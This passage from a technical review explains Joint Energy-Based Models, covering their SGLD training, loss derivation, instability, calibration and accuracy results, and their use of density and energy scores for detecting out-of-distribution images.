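Dai and Du also give a simple loss with the right gradient: the energy of the real image minus the energy of the sample. The sample is held fixed, so the update ignores how it would have changed with the weights. For a JEM, this loss is LSE(f(x̂)) − LSE(f(x)), where x is the real image and x̂ is the sample. Only the gradient of this loss is meaningful. Its value is not a likelihood, so a falling loss does not show that the model fits the data better.

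### The training loop

The remaining task is to draw samples from the model, and JEM does this approximately with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Grathwohl and colleagues took over most of the machinery from Du and Mordatch, including the replay buffer of 10,000 images and the 5% of chains that start from noise, but used 20 sampling steps instead of 60. One update of the weights goes as follows:

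1. Draw a batch of labelled training images and compute their cross-entropy.
2. Choose a starting image for each negative sample, from the buffer or from noise.
3. Take 20 SGLD steps from the starting image towards higher LSE, which means lower energy.
4. Compute the generative term from the real images and the finished negative samples, add it to the cross-entropy, and change the weights to lower the total.
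5. Put the negative samples in the replay buffer.

The step size is 1, and the noise added at each step has a standard deviation of 0.01. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, so this noise is only slightly larger than the gap between two adjacent brightness levels in a stored image, which has 256 levels. Exact sampling with steps of this size would require far more noise, so the samples follow the model's density only roughly. The real images also get Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.03.

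The buffer lets a chain continue from one round of 20 steps to the next. If each new sample replaces the one it continued, a restart rate of 5% lets a chain run for an average of 20 rounds, or 400 steps, before noise replaces it. Tieleman proposed this method, called persistent contrastive divergence, in 2008. The method relies on the weights changing slowly enough that old samples are still suitable starting points for the updated model.

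The network is a Wide ResNet with 28 layers and ten times the usual width, a standard image classifier. Training runs for 150 passes through the data with the Adam optimiser. The learning rate starts at 0.0001 and is multiplied by 0.3 after 50 passes and again after 100. Training often ran into problems, but when it went smoothly, each model took about 36 hours on one GPU.

In *Versatile Energy-Based Probabilistic Models for High Energy Physics*, Cheng and Courville (2023) used much of this recipe to model jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. They kept the same buffer size and restart rate, but replaced the Wide ResNet with a transformer and ran 24 sampling steps.

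Written out in full, the loss to minimise is

$$L = -\log p(y \mid x) + \mathrm{LSE}(f(\hat{x})) - \mathrm{LSE}(f(x))$$

Algorithm 1 in the original paper, by Grathwohl and colleagues, has a sign error. It gives the generative term as LSE(f(x)) − LSE(f(x̂)) and adds it to the cross-entropy. Minimising that sum would raise the energy of real images and lower the energy of negative samples, the reverse of the gradient formula in the same paper. Maximising it would correct the generative term but train the classifier to be wrong. Cheng and Courville write the term as the energy of the data minus the energy of the samples, which is correct for minimisation.

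With the correct signs, the loss simplifies. The cross-entropy equals LSE(f(x)) − f(x)[y], so the LSE of the real image appears once with each sign and cancels:

$$L = \mathrm{LSE}(f(\hat{x})) - f(x)[y]$$

Suppose a real image has logits of 2 and 0, with the first class correct, and a negative sample has logits of 3 and 1. The cross-entropy is 0.13 and the generative term is 3.13 − 2.13 = 1, for a total of 1.13. The short formula gives the same total, 3.13 − 2 = 1.13.

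On the real image, the cross-entropy lowers the wrong logit with a strength of 0.12 and the generative term raises it equally, so the two cancel. Together they raise the correct logit with a strength of 1, and all the downward pressure comes from the negative samples. The classifier in a JEM therefore depends on the quality of the negative samples too. If they are poor, the network can lower the loss by raising every logit on real images, without separating the classes any better.

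### Why the likelihood has a label part and an image part

Fitting the joint density means raising log p(x, y), and there are several ways to do it. Grathwohl and colleagues split it as

$$\log p(x, y) = \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x)$$

Grathwohl and colleagues split the training objective into log p(y|x) and log p(x) because classification mattered most to them. The first term comes from a softmax over ten classes, so its gradient is exact for the images in the batch. The gradient of the second term is biased because it relies on a finite number of sampling steps, but the split keeps this bias out of the classification term.

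The argument is right about the two terms, but separating them gives the classifier only limited protection. Both terms update the same weights, and with equal weighting they combine into the short formula above, in which only the negative samples push the logits down. A biased sampler can therefore still distort the classifier. The split is still useful because it allows a different weight for each term and training on unlabelled images, which can contribute only to log p(x).

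The 2019 algorithm adds the two terms with equal weight. Chang Ortega and colleagues trained JEMs with eleven different mixes of the two and found that their gradients can differ in size by orders of magnitude, so a nominally equal mix can be almost entirely one task. They rescaled the generative gradient to the size of the label gradient before mixing, because otherwise the mixing weight behaved erratically and training became unstable.

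The other obvious split is by class, as log p(x|y) + log p(y), with a separate density for the images of each class. Xie, Lu and colleagues (2016), in *A Theory of Generative ConvNet*, had already connected classifiers with energy models this way. For each class c they defined

$$p(x \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z_c} \exp(f_c(x))\, q(x)$$

where f_c(x) is the classifier's score for the class and q is Gaussian white noise. Multiplying by q makes very large pixel values improbable, which keeps the density finite in total without a limit on the pixel range. The important difference from JEM is that every class has its own constant Z_c.

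Bayes' rule turns these class densities into a classifier. If ρ_c is the share of images in class c, then

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(f_c(x) + b_c)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(f_{c'}(x) + b_{c'})}, \qquad b_c = \log \rho_c - \log Z_c$$

up to a constant that is the same for all classes. *Learning Energy-Based Models as Generative ConvNets via Multi-grid Modeling and Sampling* (2017) has the same relation. The result is a softmax again, but only after adding a bias that contains the unknown log Z_c. Suppose that an image scores 5 for cat and 3 for dog, that log Z is 10 for cat and 4 for dog, and that the classes are equally common. The log densities, leaving out the shared factor q, are −5 for cat and −1 for dog. The image is e^4, or about 55, times as likely under dog, although cat has the higher score.

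To test whether the choice of split matters, Grathwohl and colleagues trained their own network to maximise the class-by-class likelihood. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 30.1%, compared with 92.9% for the standard JEM, and its generated images were worse, with an FID of 61.8 instead of 38.4.

Training by class hurts accuracy because it never fixes the levels of the ten logits relative to one another. The loss for class y is f(x̂)[y] − f(x)[y], where x̂ is now a sample from the density of that class. Adding 10 to the truck logit of every image changes both terms equally, so the loss stays the same, but the classifier would label far more images as trucks. In the standard JEM loss, the same change would lower the loss on real trucks by 10 but raise the LSE of the negative samples, and the increase outweighs the reduction if too many samples become trucks.

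The ablation is strong evidence for sharing one constant across classes, but it does not show that class densities make bad classifiers in general. Fitting one bias per class on labelled images would correct constant offsets like the one in the truck example. Xie and colleagues include such a bias in their formula, and Grathwohl and colleagues object that the class-by-class model needs these additional parameters.

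In a smaller experiment, Grathwohl and colleagues drew the negative samples by picking a class at random, sampling an image from that class's density and discarding the label, instead of sampling directly from p(x). The images looked better to people, but accuracy fell from 92.9% to 91.2%, so they sampled from p(x) in their other experiments.

### Accuracy

JEM reaches 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.8% for a plain Wide ResNet. Most of this gap comes from removing batch normalisation, which lowers accuracy even without density training. The plain network uses batch normalisation to rescale features by their mean and variance over the current batch. During training, the output for an image therefore depends on the other images in the batch, so the image has no single energy. Grathwohl and colleagues removed batch normalisation to avoid this. The figures in the table are theirs,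 except the CIFAR-100 result for a network with batch normalisation, which comes from *JEM++* (Yang and Ji, 2021).

| Training set | Plain, with batch normalisation | Plain, without | JEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.8% | 93.6% | 92.9% |
| SVHN | 97.7% | 96.6% | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.9% | 74.2% | 72.2% |

On CIFAR-10, the generative term accounts for 0.7 of the 2.9 points of accuracy lost. It lowers accuracy by 2 points on CIFAR-100 and does not lower it on SVHN. The network without batch normalisation is the fairer baseline for judging the effect of joint training, although someone choosing a classifier would compare JEM with the more accurate network that uses batch normalisation.

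Earlier models that combined classification with generation were far less accurate than a JEM at classifying CIFAR-10 images. Two normalizing flows, Glow and Residual Flow, reached 67.6% and 70.3% accuracy. Flows have to be invertible, which rules out most good classifier designs, while a JEM can use almost any network that outputs logits.

JEM's accuracy fell further behind the plain network's when there were fewer labels. When Grathwohl and colleagues trained on only 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, the plain network reached 78.0% and JEM 74.9%. They then also trained the generative term on the rest of the training set, without labels. Accuracy did not improve, which surprised them, since a better model of the images might be expected to help the classifier.

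### Calibration and robustness

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 90% of the images to which it gives a highest label probability of 0.9. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts the test images into buckets by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bucket by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\, \bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

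Here B_m is one of M buckets and n is the number of images. Suppose one bucket holds 60 of 100 images, with an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.80, and another holds the remaining 40, with an average confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.55. The error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

Grathwohl and colleagues used 20 buckets to measure calibration and tested mainly on CIFAR-100, where classifiers make enough mistakes for the measure to be informative. The plain network without batch normalisation was highly overconfident. JEM was almost perfectly calibrated, though its accuracy was two points lower. JEM was also better calibrated on CIFAR-10, but both networks did well there. In the experiment with 4,000 labels, adding the unlabelled images noticeably improved calibration but not accuracy.

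JEM needs no additional data for calibration, unlike Platt scaling, a standard method that adjusts a finished classifier's probabilities. But Platt scaling takes much less computation than JEM's 20 sampling steps per update, so calibration alone is a weak reason to train a JEM. The test images also came from the same source as the training images, so good calibration on them does not mean that the network will be less confident on unfamiliar images.

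Adversarial attacks alter an image slightly to change the label a network gives it. JEM was also more robust to these attacks than the plain network, and running a few sampling steps on the image before classifying it improved its robustness further. For many sizes of alteration, JEM was still less robust than networks trained specifically to resist such attacks.

### The generated images and their densities

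JEM's FID on CIFAR-10 was 38.4, close to the 37.9 of Du and Mordatch's energy model. Specialised generators did better, with 25.5 for SNGAN, a generative adversarial network, and 25.3 for NCSN, which learns the gradient of the log density directly.

These comparisons are inexact because of how Grathwohl and colleagues chose the samples they scored. They took samples from the replay buffer instead of running new chains, pooled buffers from several late stages of training, and kept only the tenth of the samples with the highest label probability. Pooling and selection raised the inception score, another measure of image quality for which higher is better, to 8.76, from 7.82 for unselected samples from a single buffer. Yang and Ji, who scored a single model, considered a fair comparison with JEM difficult for this reason.

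FID scores also depend on the software used to compute them. The 48.9 listed for Glow comes from an earlier paper, and when Grathwohl and colleagues scored a Glow model with the code they used for JEM, they got 107. JEM's lead over flows is therefore probably real and may be larger than the published table shows, but its half-point difference from Du and Mordatch's model means little.

d'Hondt, Kwolek and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data*, adapted JEM to tables of numbers and categories and compared it with other joint models on 29 datasets. As with images, the energy-based models classified competitively but generated less realistic samples than the best alternatives.

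The kinds of images to which a JEM assigns high density are more relevant to detection. Grathwohl and colleagues ranked their CIFAR-10 model's generated images by log p(x) and found that the values clustered around a different mean for each class. Automobiles had the highest mean and made up all of the 100 images with the highest density. Within a class, the highest-density images showed a centred object on a white background, while the lowest-density images had colourful backgrounds such as forest.

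The joint energy-based model's apparent preference for plain images looks like a milder form of the bias found in flows and PixelCNNs. The evidence is informal because it comes from looking at generated images, not from measuring the complexity of real ones. If the pattern holds for real photographs, a frog among leaves would score lower than a car on a white background, although both are familiar. A single threshold on log p(x) would then have to accept the frog while rejecting plain images of unfamiliar things, even though the bias would raise their scores.

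## Why the original training is slow and breaks down (2019)

The gradient formula for the generative term is exact, and Song and Kingma note that one true sample from the model is enough for an unbiased estimate. The difficulty in JEM training is producing that sample. SGLD takes a lot of computation, its images only loosely follow the model's density, and occasionally one of them ruins the network. Grathwohl and colleagues describe these problems in their paper's appendix and consider them the most important obstacle to using energy models at scale.

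### Twenty steps for every update

Each SGLD step computes the gradient of the energy with respect to the pixels. This requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, about as much computation as one training update of an ordinary classifier. A JEM update runs 20 such steps, then one pass for the real images and one for the finished negative samples, so it takes about 22 times as much computation as a classifier update. The steps have to run in sequence because each one starts from the image that the previous one produced, so adding GPUs allows more chains to run in parallel but doesn't make each chain finish sooner.

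Yang and Ji timed the original JEM at 30.1 minutes per epoch (one pass through the CIFAR-10 training set). At that rate, the full 150 epochs take 75 hours, about twice the 36 hours that Grathwohl and colleagues needed on their own hardware. Other density models are also slow to train. Du and Mordatch list 48 GPU-hours for their energy model and 1,300 each for Glow and PixelCNN++. But someone who already has a classifier and wants it to detect unfamiliar inputs will compare JEM's training time with the classifier's.

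### Too little noise for the step size

A proper SGLD step ties the noise to the step size α:

$$x_{i+1} = x_i - \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\nabla_x E(x_i) + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \alpha)$$

The noise has variance α. If α shrinks on a suitable schedule, the images converge to samples from exp(−E)/Z as the number of steps grows. JEM moves each image by one full gradient, which corresponds to α = 2, so the matching noise would have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. That much noise would overwhelm any image in a single step, so JEM uses a standard deviation of 0.01.

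Shrinking the step to match the noise would make sampling impractically slow. With noise of 0.01, α would be 0.0001, and each step would move the image by 0.00005 times the gradient. The chain would need 20,000 times as many steps to travel as far downhill. Grathwohl and colleagues note that when steps are large enough to be informative, the correct amount of noise overwhelms the gradient. They therefore accepted a biased sampler, as most earlier work on energy models of images had done.

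Their settings also determine which density this sampler would draw from if it ran long enough with small steps. A Langevin process at temperature T has noise of variance αT, and it samples exp(−E/T) instead of exp(−E). For JEM,

$$\alpha T = 0.01^2, \qquad T = \frac{0.0001}{2} = 0.00005$$

Grathwohl and colleagues do not give this figure, but temperatures are familiar in this literature. *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model* (Nijkamp, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) writes the energy as −f(x)/T, with a small T chosen in advance, and its published code uses the same gradient step and the same noise of 0.01. *Learning the Stein Discrepancy for Training and Evaluating Energy-Based Models without Sampling* (2020) also describes the separate noise setting as a temperature parameter that speeds up a slow sampler.

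A one-pixel example shows where the calculation holds. For the energy E(x) = hx²/2, where h is the curvature, JEM's update multiplies x by 1 − h and adds noise, and x settles at a variance of 0.0001/(2h − h²). The density exp(−E/T) has a variance of 0.00005/h. With h = 0.1 the two variances are close, at 0.00053 and 0.00050. With h = 1 the sampler's variance is twice the density's, and from h = 2 upwards the chain never settles. Real chains also stop after 20 steps, or a few hundred if they continue from the buffer, and the weights change in the meantime. So 0.00005 is the temperature of the update rule's target density, but the actual negative samples may not follow that density.

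The temperature still affects whether exp(−E) can be read as the density of the data. If two images differ in energy by 0.001, the one with lower energy is 1.001 times as likely as the other under exp(−E). At a temperature of 0.00005, it is e^20, or about 485 million, times as likely. The training rule compares real images with the sampler's output, so if the chains reached their target, training would fit the colder density to the data. Energy gaps from a JEM are therefore not a sound basis for saying how many times likelier one image is than another.

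Rankings are safe from this problem. Dividing every energy by the same positive number keeps them in the same order, so a given network has the same AUROC and FPR95 at any assumed temperature. (Training with a different amount of noise would produce a different network, which might rank images differently.)

The label part of a JEM depends on the scale of the logits. Its softmax uses a temperature of 1. At the density's temperature of 0.00005, a lead of 0.001 in one logit would make the label practically certain. The classifier and the density therefore use the same logits at different temperatures, and the single formula exp(f(x)[y])/Z no longer describes both. The two loss terms are nominally weighted equally, but the gradient of the generative term is 0.00005 times the gradient of the negative log-likelihood for the density at the lower temperature. For another class of energy models,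 *Training Energy-Based Models with Non-MCMC Samplers and Efficient Temperature Estimation* (2025) proposes estimating the sampler's effective temperature during training and adapting the model to it, instead of assuming that it is 1.

### Fresh chains and stored chains

A chain that starts from noise has to reach a plausible image within a single update. Grathwohl and colleagues needed at least 80 steps per update to train stably this way, and even those models diverged late in training. Continuing old chains from the replay buffer cut the number to 20 but made training noticeably less stable. The team chose the buffer for its speed, but advises others to start chains from noise if they have the time.

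The buffer adds two more settings, its size and the restart rate. Grathwohl and colleagues found both important for stability and knew of no general recipe for choosing either. Du and Mordatch found that the size made little difference above about 10,000 images. On images of handwritten digits, they bounded the log-likelihood between 1,925 and 2,218 with the buffer, and between 381 and 482 with plain persistent chains.

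Grathwohl and colleagues noticed that young chains in the buffer of their CIFAR-10 models almost always looked like frogs, and old ones almost always looked like cars. If the chains were sampling the model's density, a chain's age would be unrelated to its class once it had settled. The researchers attributed the pattern to a degeneracy of stored chains, since fresh chains all have the same length and could not show it.

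The training rule allows this because it compares real images with negative samples only on average. With a restart rate of 5%, about a tenth of the chains in any batch are in their first two rounds of sampling. If all of those were frogs, the batch would contain about the right share of frogs, even though no single chain moved between classes as it would under a proper sampler. The same model also gave automobiles the highest average log p(x) of any class, which fits with chains ending as cars. A sampler with so little noise mostly moves downhill in energy, so a chain that runs long enough should end where the energy is lowest.

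### What the energy means if the chains never converge

*On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models* (Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues, 2019) examines how the sampler shapes the energy that a network learns. MCMC, or Markov chain Monte Carlo, is the family of sampling methods that includes SGLD. Nijkamp and colleagues trained their networks without labels. They call training convergent if the negative samples approximately follow the model's own density. They found that training does not need to be convergent, contrary to what earlier researchers had assumed, and that realistic images are easier to obtain when it is not.

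When chains start from noise and run for 100 steps, the loss depends only on where they are at step 100, so the network can learn slopes of the right steepness to carry noise to a plausible image in 100 steps. Measurements in the companion paper by Nijkamp, Zhu and colleagues support this. As the number of steps rose from 5 to 100, the average size of the energy gradient along the chain fell from 7.78 to 0.49. The total path, steps multiplied by gradient, was therefore 39 with 5 steps and 49 with 100. A random noise image and a CIFAR-10 photograph are about 42 apart on this pixel scale, so the network had adjusted its slopes to the distance to be covered. Longer chains produced better images, with an FID of 64 instead of 213, but even 100-step chains used most of their steps to get from noise to an image.

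Such training does not control how the chains behave after their last step. When Nijkamp and colleagues kept the chains running, the images became oversaturated and fell to much lower energies than real photographs have. They found the same defect in every earlier model of this kind that they examined, including one by Du and Mordatch. A density that follows the learned energy would put most of its probability on these oversaturated images. Nijkamp and colleagues conclude that a network trained this way should not be called an approximate density of its training data.

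In the companion paper, they describe the method as learning "a wrong sampler of a wrong model". They keep the short chain as an image generator and discard the energy, which a detector needs. Their experiments in one and two dimensions are slightly more encouraging for detection, because the learned energy had its low points in the right places, although it was much too sharp. Toy data can't establish whether the energy orders inputs as well in 3,072 dimensions.

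Convergent training is possible but slow. Nijkamp and colleagues achieved it on small images using stored chains, 500 steps per update and noise of 0.015, matched to the step size. They estimate that starting from noise instead would take about 20,000 steps. They had to replace the Adam optimiser with plain gradient descent because Adam seemed to interfere. To their knowledge, their networks were the first of this kind whose long-run samples looked realistic.

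JEM's noise of 0.01 is close to the 0.015 used by Nijkamp and colleagues, and multiplying JEM's energies by 20,000 would make its gradient step and noise properly matched. For the image density alone, the low temperature is therefore largely a choice of scale for the energy. The number of steps is a more serious difference, since JEM takes 20 and convergent training took 500. JEM also uses Adam. Nijkamp and colleagues did not test JEM, which appeared nine months later, but its training setup is much closer to the ones that failed to converge.

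### How training runs away

Nijkamp and colleagues also explain why training is ever stable. They track the average energy of the real images minus that of the negative samples. When the difference is negative, the samples have higher energy than the real images, and the next update widens the gap, which they call expansion. When it is positive, the samples have lower energy, and the update narrows the gap, which they call contraction. Expansion tends to make the energy's gradients steeper. Steeper gradients take the sampler to lower energies, until the samples fall below the real images in energy and contraction begins. Contraction flattens the gradients, so the samples no longer reach such low energies, and expansion resumes. In healthy training, the two phases alternate within a few batches.

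Training breaks down after too many contraction updates or too many expansion updates in a row. A long run of contraction makes the energy the same for every image. Stored chains with little noise are prone to this collapse because they reach energies below the data's too easily. Nijkamp and colleagues credit the occasional restarts from noise in Du and Mordatch's method with preventing this collapse, and JEM has the same restarts. A long run of expansion sends the energy of real images towards minus infinity and that of the samples towards plus infinity, while the slopes grow without limit.

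The divergence that Grathwohl and colleagues describe seems to be expansion triggered by a single image. Occasionally, an update draws a buffer sample with energy far above average, higher even than that of fresh noise. The gradient from this sample is orders of magnitude larger than those from the others, and the model diverges.

The form of the loss helps explain why nothing limits the effect of such a sample. Cross-entropy cannot fall below zero, and its gradient with respect to the logits shrinks as the predicted probability of the correct label approaches 1. The generative term pushes a negative sample's logits down with a total strength of 1, however low they are. The gradient for the weights is the gradient for the logits multiplied by the sensitivity of the logits to the weights. In a network without normalisation, this sensitivity is usually high when outputs are extreme, because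 the internal activations are usually large too. In *Stabilized Training of Joint Energy-Based Models and Their Practical Applications* (2023), Sustek, Sadhu and colleagues suspected the same asymmetry, in which softmax probabilities stay between 0 and 1 but the energy term can grow arbitrarily large when the sampler returns poor images. They could not train a JEM on speech sounds until they changed the procedure.

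Grathwohl and colleagues tried clipping the gradients, clipping the energies and ignoring examples with atypical energies, among many other heuristics. None of these stabilised training without harming the classifier and the generated images. Lowering the learning rate and taking more sampling steps per update consistently helped, but both slow learning down. In practice, they mostly went back to a saved checkpoint and continued with a different random seed. This worked less well late in training, so they then raised the number of sampling steps from 20 to 40. Knopov (2026), in *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation*, used 40 steps throughout, and all four runs still diverged.

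The single-outlier explanation is based on watching runs fail, and no experiment in the original paper isolates it. Yang and Ji's observation of samples with extreme pixel values at the moment of divergence is compatible with it, though they considered the cause still under investigation. The failed repairs are a reason to doubt the explanation, because leaving out the bad sample should have fixed training if that sample were the whole problem. The outlier may instead be the first visible sign that the sampler no longer works well on the current energy function. This is consistent with Du and Mordatch's experience. They trained until the sampler could no longer bring its images down to energies near those of the data, and they found that more sampling steps postponed this point.

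The published settings are not enough to reproduce the work. Yang and Ji ran the official code with 20 steps and found that it regularly diverged before epoch 60 of the planned 150. With a learning rate above 0.0001, it usually failed within the first epochs. To produce a finished JEM in 2019, someone had to watch the run, restart it and adjust it by hand, and different restarts could have produced a different model.

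### No likelihood to watch

The progress of a JEM can't be checked by computing the likelihood of held-out images after every epoch, as it can with a normalizing flow. Du and Mordatch could not estimate the likelihood for their CIFAR-10 model in two days, even with more than 300,000 chains of annealed importance sampling, which move gradually from a simple known distribution to the model's. Even for handwritten digits, their bounds on the log-likelihood were almost 300 apart.

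Training does compute the energy gap between real and generated images, but this gap is a poor measure of how well the model has learned. Perfect learning and sampling would bring it to zero, but so would assigning every image the same energy. Nijkamp and colleagues found that networks learn to balance the two energies after only a few updates, long before they have learned much about the data. A wide gap is therefore a sign that learning or sampling has failed, but a narrow gap is little evidence that both have worked.

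Accuracy doesn't show whether the density model works either. A JEM whose LSE had become constant could still classify well, but its density score would be useless for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

The remaining way to monitor training is to look at the generated images, as Grathwohl and colleagues did to judge whether the model was learning. They point out that this doesn't work for data that people can't judge by eye, and that the images come from an approximation to the model. Short-run sampling can also produce good images even when the true low points of the energy function are oversaturated nonsense. Du and Mordatch found another indicator, their AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images, which rose as training progressed. It is worth monitoring, but anyone who uses it to decide when to stop training can no longer treat it as an independent test of detection.

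## The first detection results, and the same score from an ordinary classifier (2019 to 2020)

In the 2019 paper that introduced JEM, Grathwohl and colleagues also tested whether their CIFAR-10 model could detect unfamiliar inputs. Its density separated images of house numbers from CIFAR-10 images far better than Glow's density did, but an ordinary classifier's confidence did better still. In October 2020, a second group applied JEM's density formula to an ordinary classifier, trained without a generative term, and reported higher AUROCs than JEM's density had achieved.

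### JEM's three scores

Besides density and confidence scores, Grathwohl and colleagues compute a third score from a JEM. They call it approximate mass, and it uses the slope of the log density at the image. The table gives the AUROCs for all three scores, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set. Blends are mixtures of CIFAR-10 images, and the constant set repeats one image whose values are all zero.

| Score | Network | SVHN | Blends | CIFAR-100 | CelebA | Uniform noise | Constant |
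|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | Glow | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Density | Du and Mordatch's model | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| Density | JEM | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.51 |
| Confidence | Plain Wide ResNet | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Confidence | Du and Mordatch's model | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Confidence | JEM | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.84 |
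| Approximate mass | Glow | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.99 | none |
| Approximate mass | Du and Mordatch's model | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.0 |
| Approximate mass | JEM | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 1.0 | 0.75 |

JEM is a clear improvement as a density model. It beats Glow on all four photographic sets, and Du and Mordatch's model on all but the blends. Grathwohl and colleagues write that JEM consistently gives familiar data higher likelihoods. The ranking does go in that direction, but an AUROC of 0.67 means that JEM still gives the unfamiliar image the higher likelihood in about a third of pairs.

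The plain classifier's confidence beats JEM's density by 0.26 on SVHN, 0.18 on CIFAR-100 and 0.12 on blends. JEM's density wins on CelebA, 0.75 to 0.62, and by a small margin on uniform noise. The CelebA result is weak support for using the density, though, because JEM's own confidence scores 0.79 there. JEM's density beats its confidence only on noise.

In detecting noise, a JEM's density score reaches 1.0, while its label confidence reaches only 0.41. A JEM can give noise ten low logits and still assign one label a high probability, because one logit is well above the others. The density score also reflects the logits' overall level, which the label probabilities don't capture. Noise is the clearest example of this in the table, but a plain classifier's confidence already scores 0.97 at detecting it.

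The constant set contains only one distinct image, so the AUROC is the share of CIFAR-10 images that score above it. JEM's AUROC of 0.51 is chance, since its density places the blank image in the middle of the CIFAR-10 images. Grathwohl and colleagues count this as a success on the grounds that JEM was the only generative model whose density could serve as a detector on this set. But JEM looks good here only because Glow and the model by Du and Mordatch rank the blank image above most or all real photographs.

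The generative term may have done more to improve the confidence score than to produce a useful density. Over the four photographic sets, detection using JEM's confidence averages 0.83, compared with 0.79 for the plain network's confidence and 0.69 for JEM's density. Nearly all of JEM's lead over the plain network comes from CelebA, and when noise and the constant image are included, the plain network leads 0.86 to 0.76. The table gives one figure per entry with no measure of spread, and the finished JEMs came from runs that were restarted and adjusted by hand, so differences of a few hundredths are weak evidence.

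Grathwohl and colleagues suggest that JEM's density improves on Du and Mordatch's because JEM also learns from labels. The largest gain, from 0.50 to 0.67 on CIFAR-100, is consistent with this, because CIFAR-100 differs from CIFAR-10 mainly in its classes. However, labels did not help Glow overall. Its class-conditional version scored 0.07 on SVHN, compared with 0.05 for the unconditional version, but did slightly worse on the other three photographic sets. JEM and Du and Mordatch's model also differ in network and training settings, so we cannot tell from the table how much the labels contributed.

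### What approximate mass measures

The approximate mass score is the negative length of the gradient of the log density with respect to the pixels:

$$s(x) = -\left\| \frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial x} \right\|_2$$

The gradient-based score is meant to catch images that have high density but lie outside the typical set, where samples fall. Grathwohl and colleagues reason that such an image must sit on a narrow spike in the density, because a wide area of high density would hold a lot of probability and samples would land there. The density changes fast around a narrow spike, so the gradient should be large. Computing the score takes one backward pass through the network.

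The reasoning fails at the top of the spike, where the gradient is zero however narrow the spike is. A measure of the density's curvature would at least reflect the narrowness. The standard Gaussian, the usual illustration of typical sets, has log density −‖x‖²/2 plus a constant. Its gradient is −x, so the score is −‖x‖, which ranks all points exactly as the density does. The origin, which has the highest density but which in high dimensions samples almost never come near, gets the best possible score.

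Something similar happens with Du and Mordatch's model on the constant image. The AUROC of 0.0 means that practically every CIFAR-10 photograph has a steeper slope than that image. Grathwohl and colleagues say that the score greatly outperforms likelihood for energy models. It does for JEM on all four photographic sets, with the largest gain on SVHN (0.67 to 0.83), but for Du and Mordatch's model it is worse than likelihood on blends and CelebA. For Glow, the score is excellent on SVHN and worse than guessing on the other three sets. Grathwohl and colleagues note that it tends to fall as Glow's likelihood rises, and that neither score is reliable.

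Since the theory is weak, JEM's good results need another explanation, and the sampler may provide one. Training compares real images with the images where the Langevin chains stop, and the chains move by following the same gradient that the score uses. The network may learn to flatten the energy around realistic images so that the chains slow down there. The score would then measure how much an input resembles a chain's usual end point, which could be useful for detection without having much to do with probability mass. No experiment in the 2019 paper tests this. Le Lan and Dinh's objection also applies to the score, because the gradient depends on the choice of coordinates, as the density does.

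### The energy score

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, dropped the generative term altogether. They take an ordinary classifier, compute

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{y} \exp\left(\frac{f(x)[y]}{T}\right)$$

and accept the image if −E(x) exceeds a threshold. With T = 1 this is exactly the energy that JEM defines. The energy score needs no retraining, no samples and no extra data, and it leaves the classifier's accuracy untouched.

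Liu and colleagues present this as a way to avoid JEM's training, which they call intractable and unstable because it requires normalised densities. JEM never computes the normalising constant Z, but their practical complaint is fair because its sampling is slow and unstable.

The energy score and the confidence score are closely related. Taking the logarithm of the highest label probability gives

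$$\log \max_y p(y \mid x) = \max_y f(x)[y] + E(x)$$

The confidence score therefore adds the highest logit to the energy. On familiar images the highest logit tends to be high and the energy low, so the two partly cancel. Liu and colleagues conclude that confidence is a biased score. In their example, the classifier's confidence was nearly the same for a CIFAR-10 photograph (1.0) and a house number (0.99), but the negative energies were clearly different, at 11.19 and 7.11.

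One pair of images can't establish which score ranks images better in general, and the cancellation is harmful only if the logits' overall level is related to familiarity. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) compares how the scores treat the lower logits. For a given highest logit, raising the others raises the energy score and lowers the confidence score, while a detector that uses only the highest logit ignores them. The best treatment depends on the network. Among three classifiers in that paper, confidence had the lowest FPR95 on a ResNet-50d, the energy score on a MobileNetV3, and the highest logit on a Swin Transformer.

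Liu and colleagues also varied the temperature T from 1 to 1,000 and found that detection got worse as T rose, so they recommend leaving it at 1. This may be because at very high temperatures the score becomes the average of the logits plus a constant. Cross-entropy training doesn't directly push that average up or down, because its gradients on the logits add up to zero. As T approaches zero, the score depends only on the highest logit.

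### Results without any retraining

The main experiment tested a Wide ResNet, trained on CIFAR-10, on six sets of unfamiliar images. Four of the sets (iSUN, Places365 and two versions of LSUN) consist of photographs of scenes.

| Unfamiliar images | FPR95, confidence | FPR95, energy | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iSUN | 56.0% | 33.7% | 0.898 | 0.926 |
| Places365 | 59.5% | 40.1% | 0.882 | 0.899 |
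| Textures | 59.3% | 52.8% | 0.885 | 0.852 |
| SVHN | 48.5% | 35.6% | 0.919 | 0.910 |
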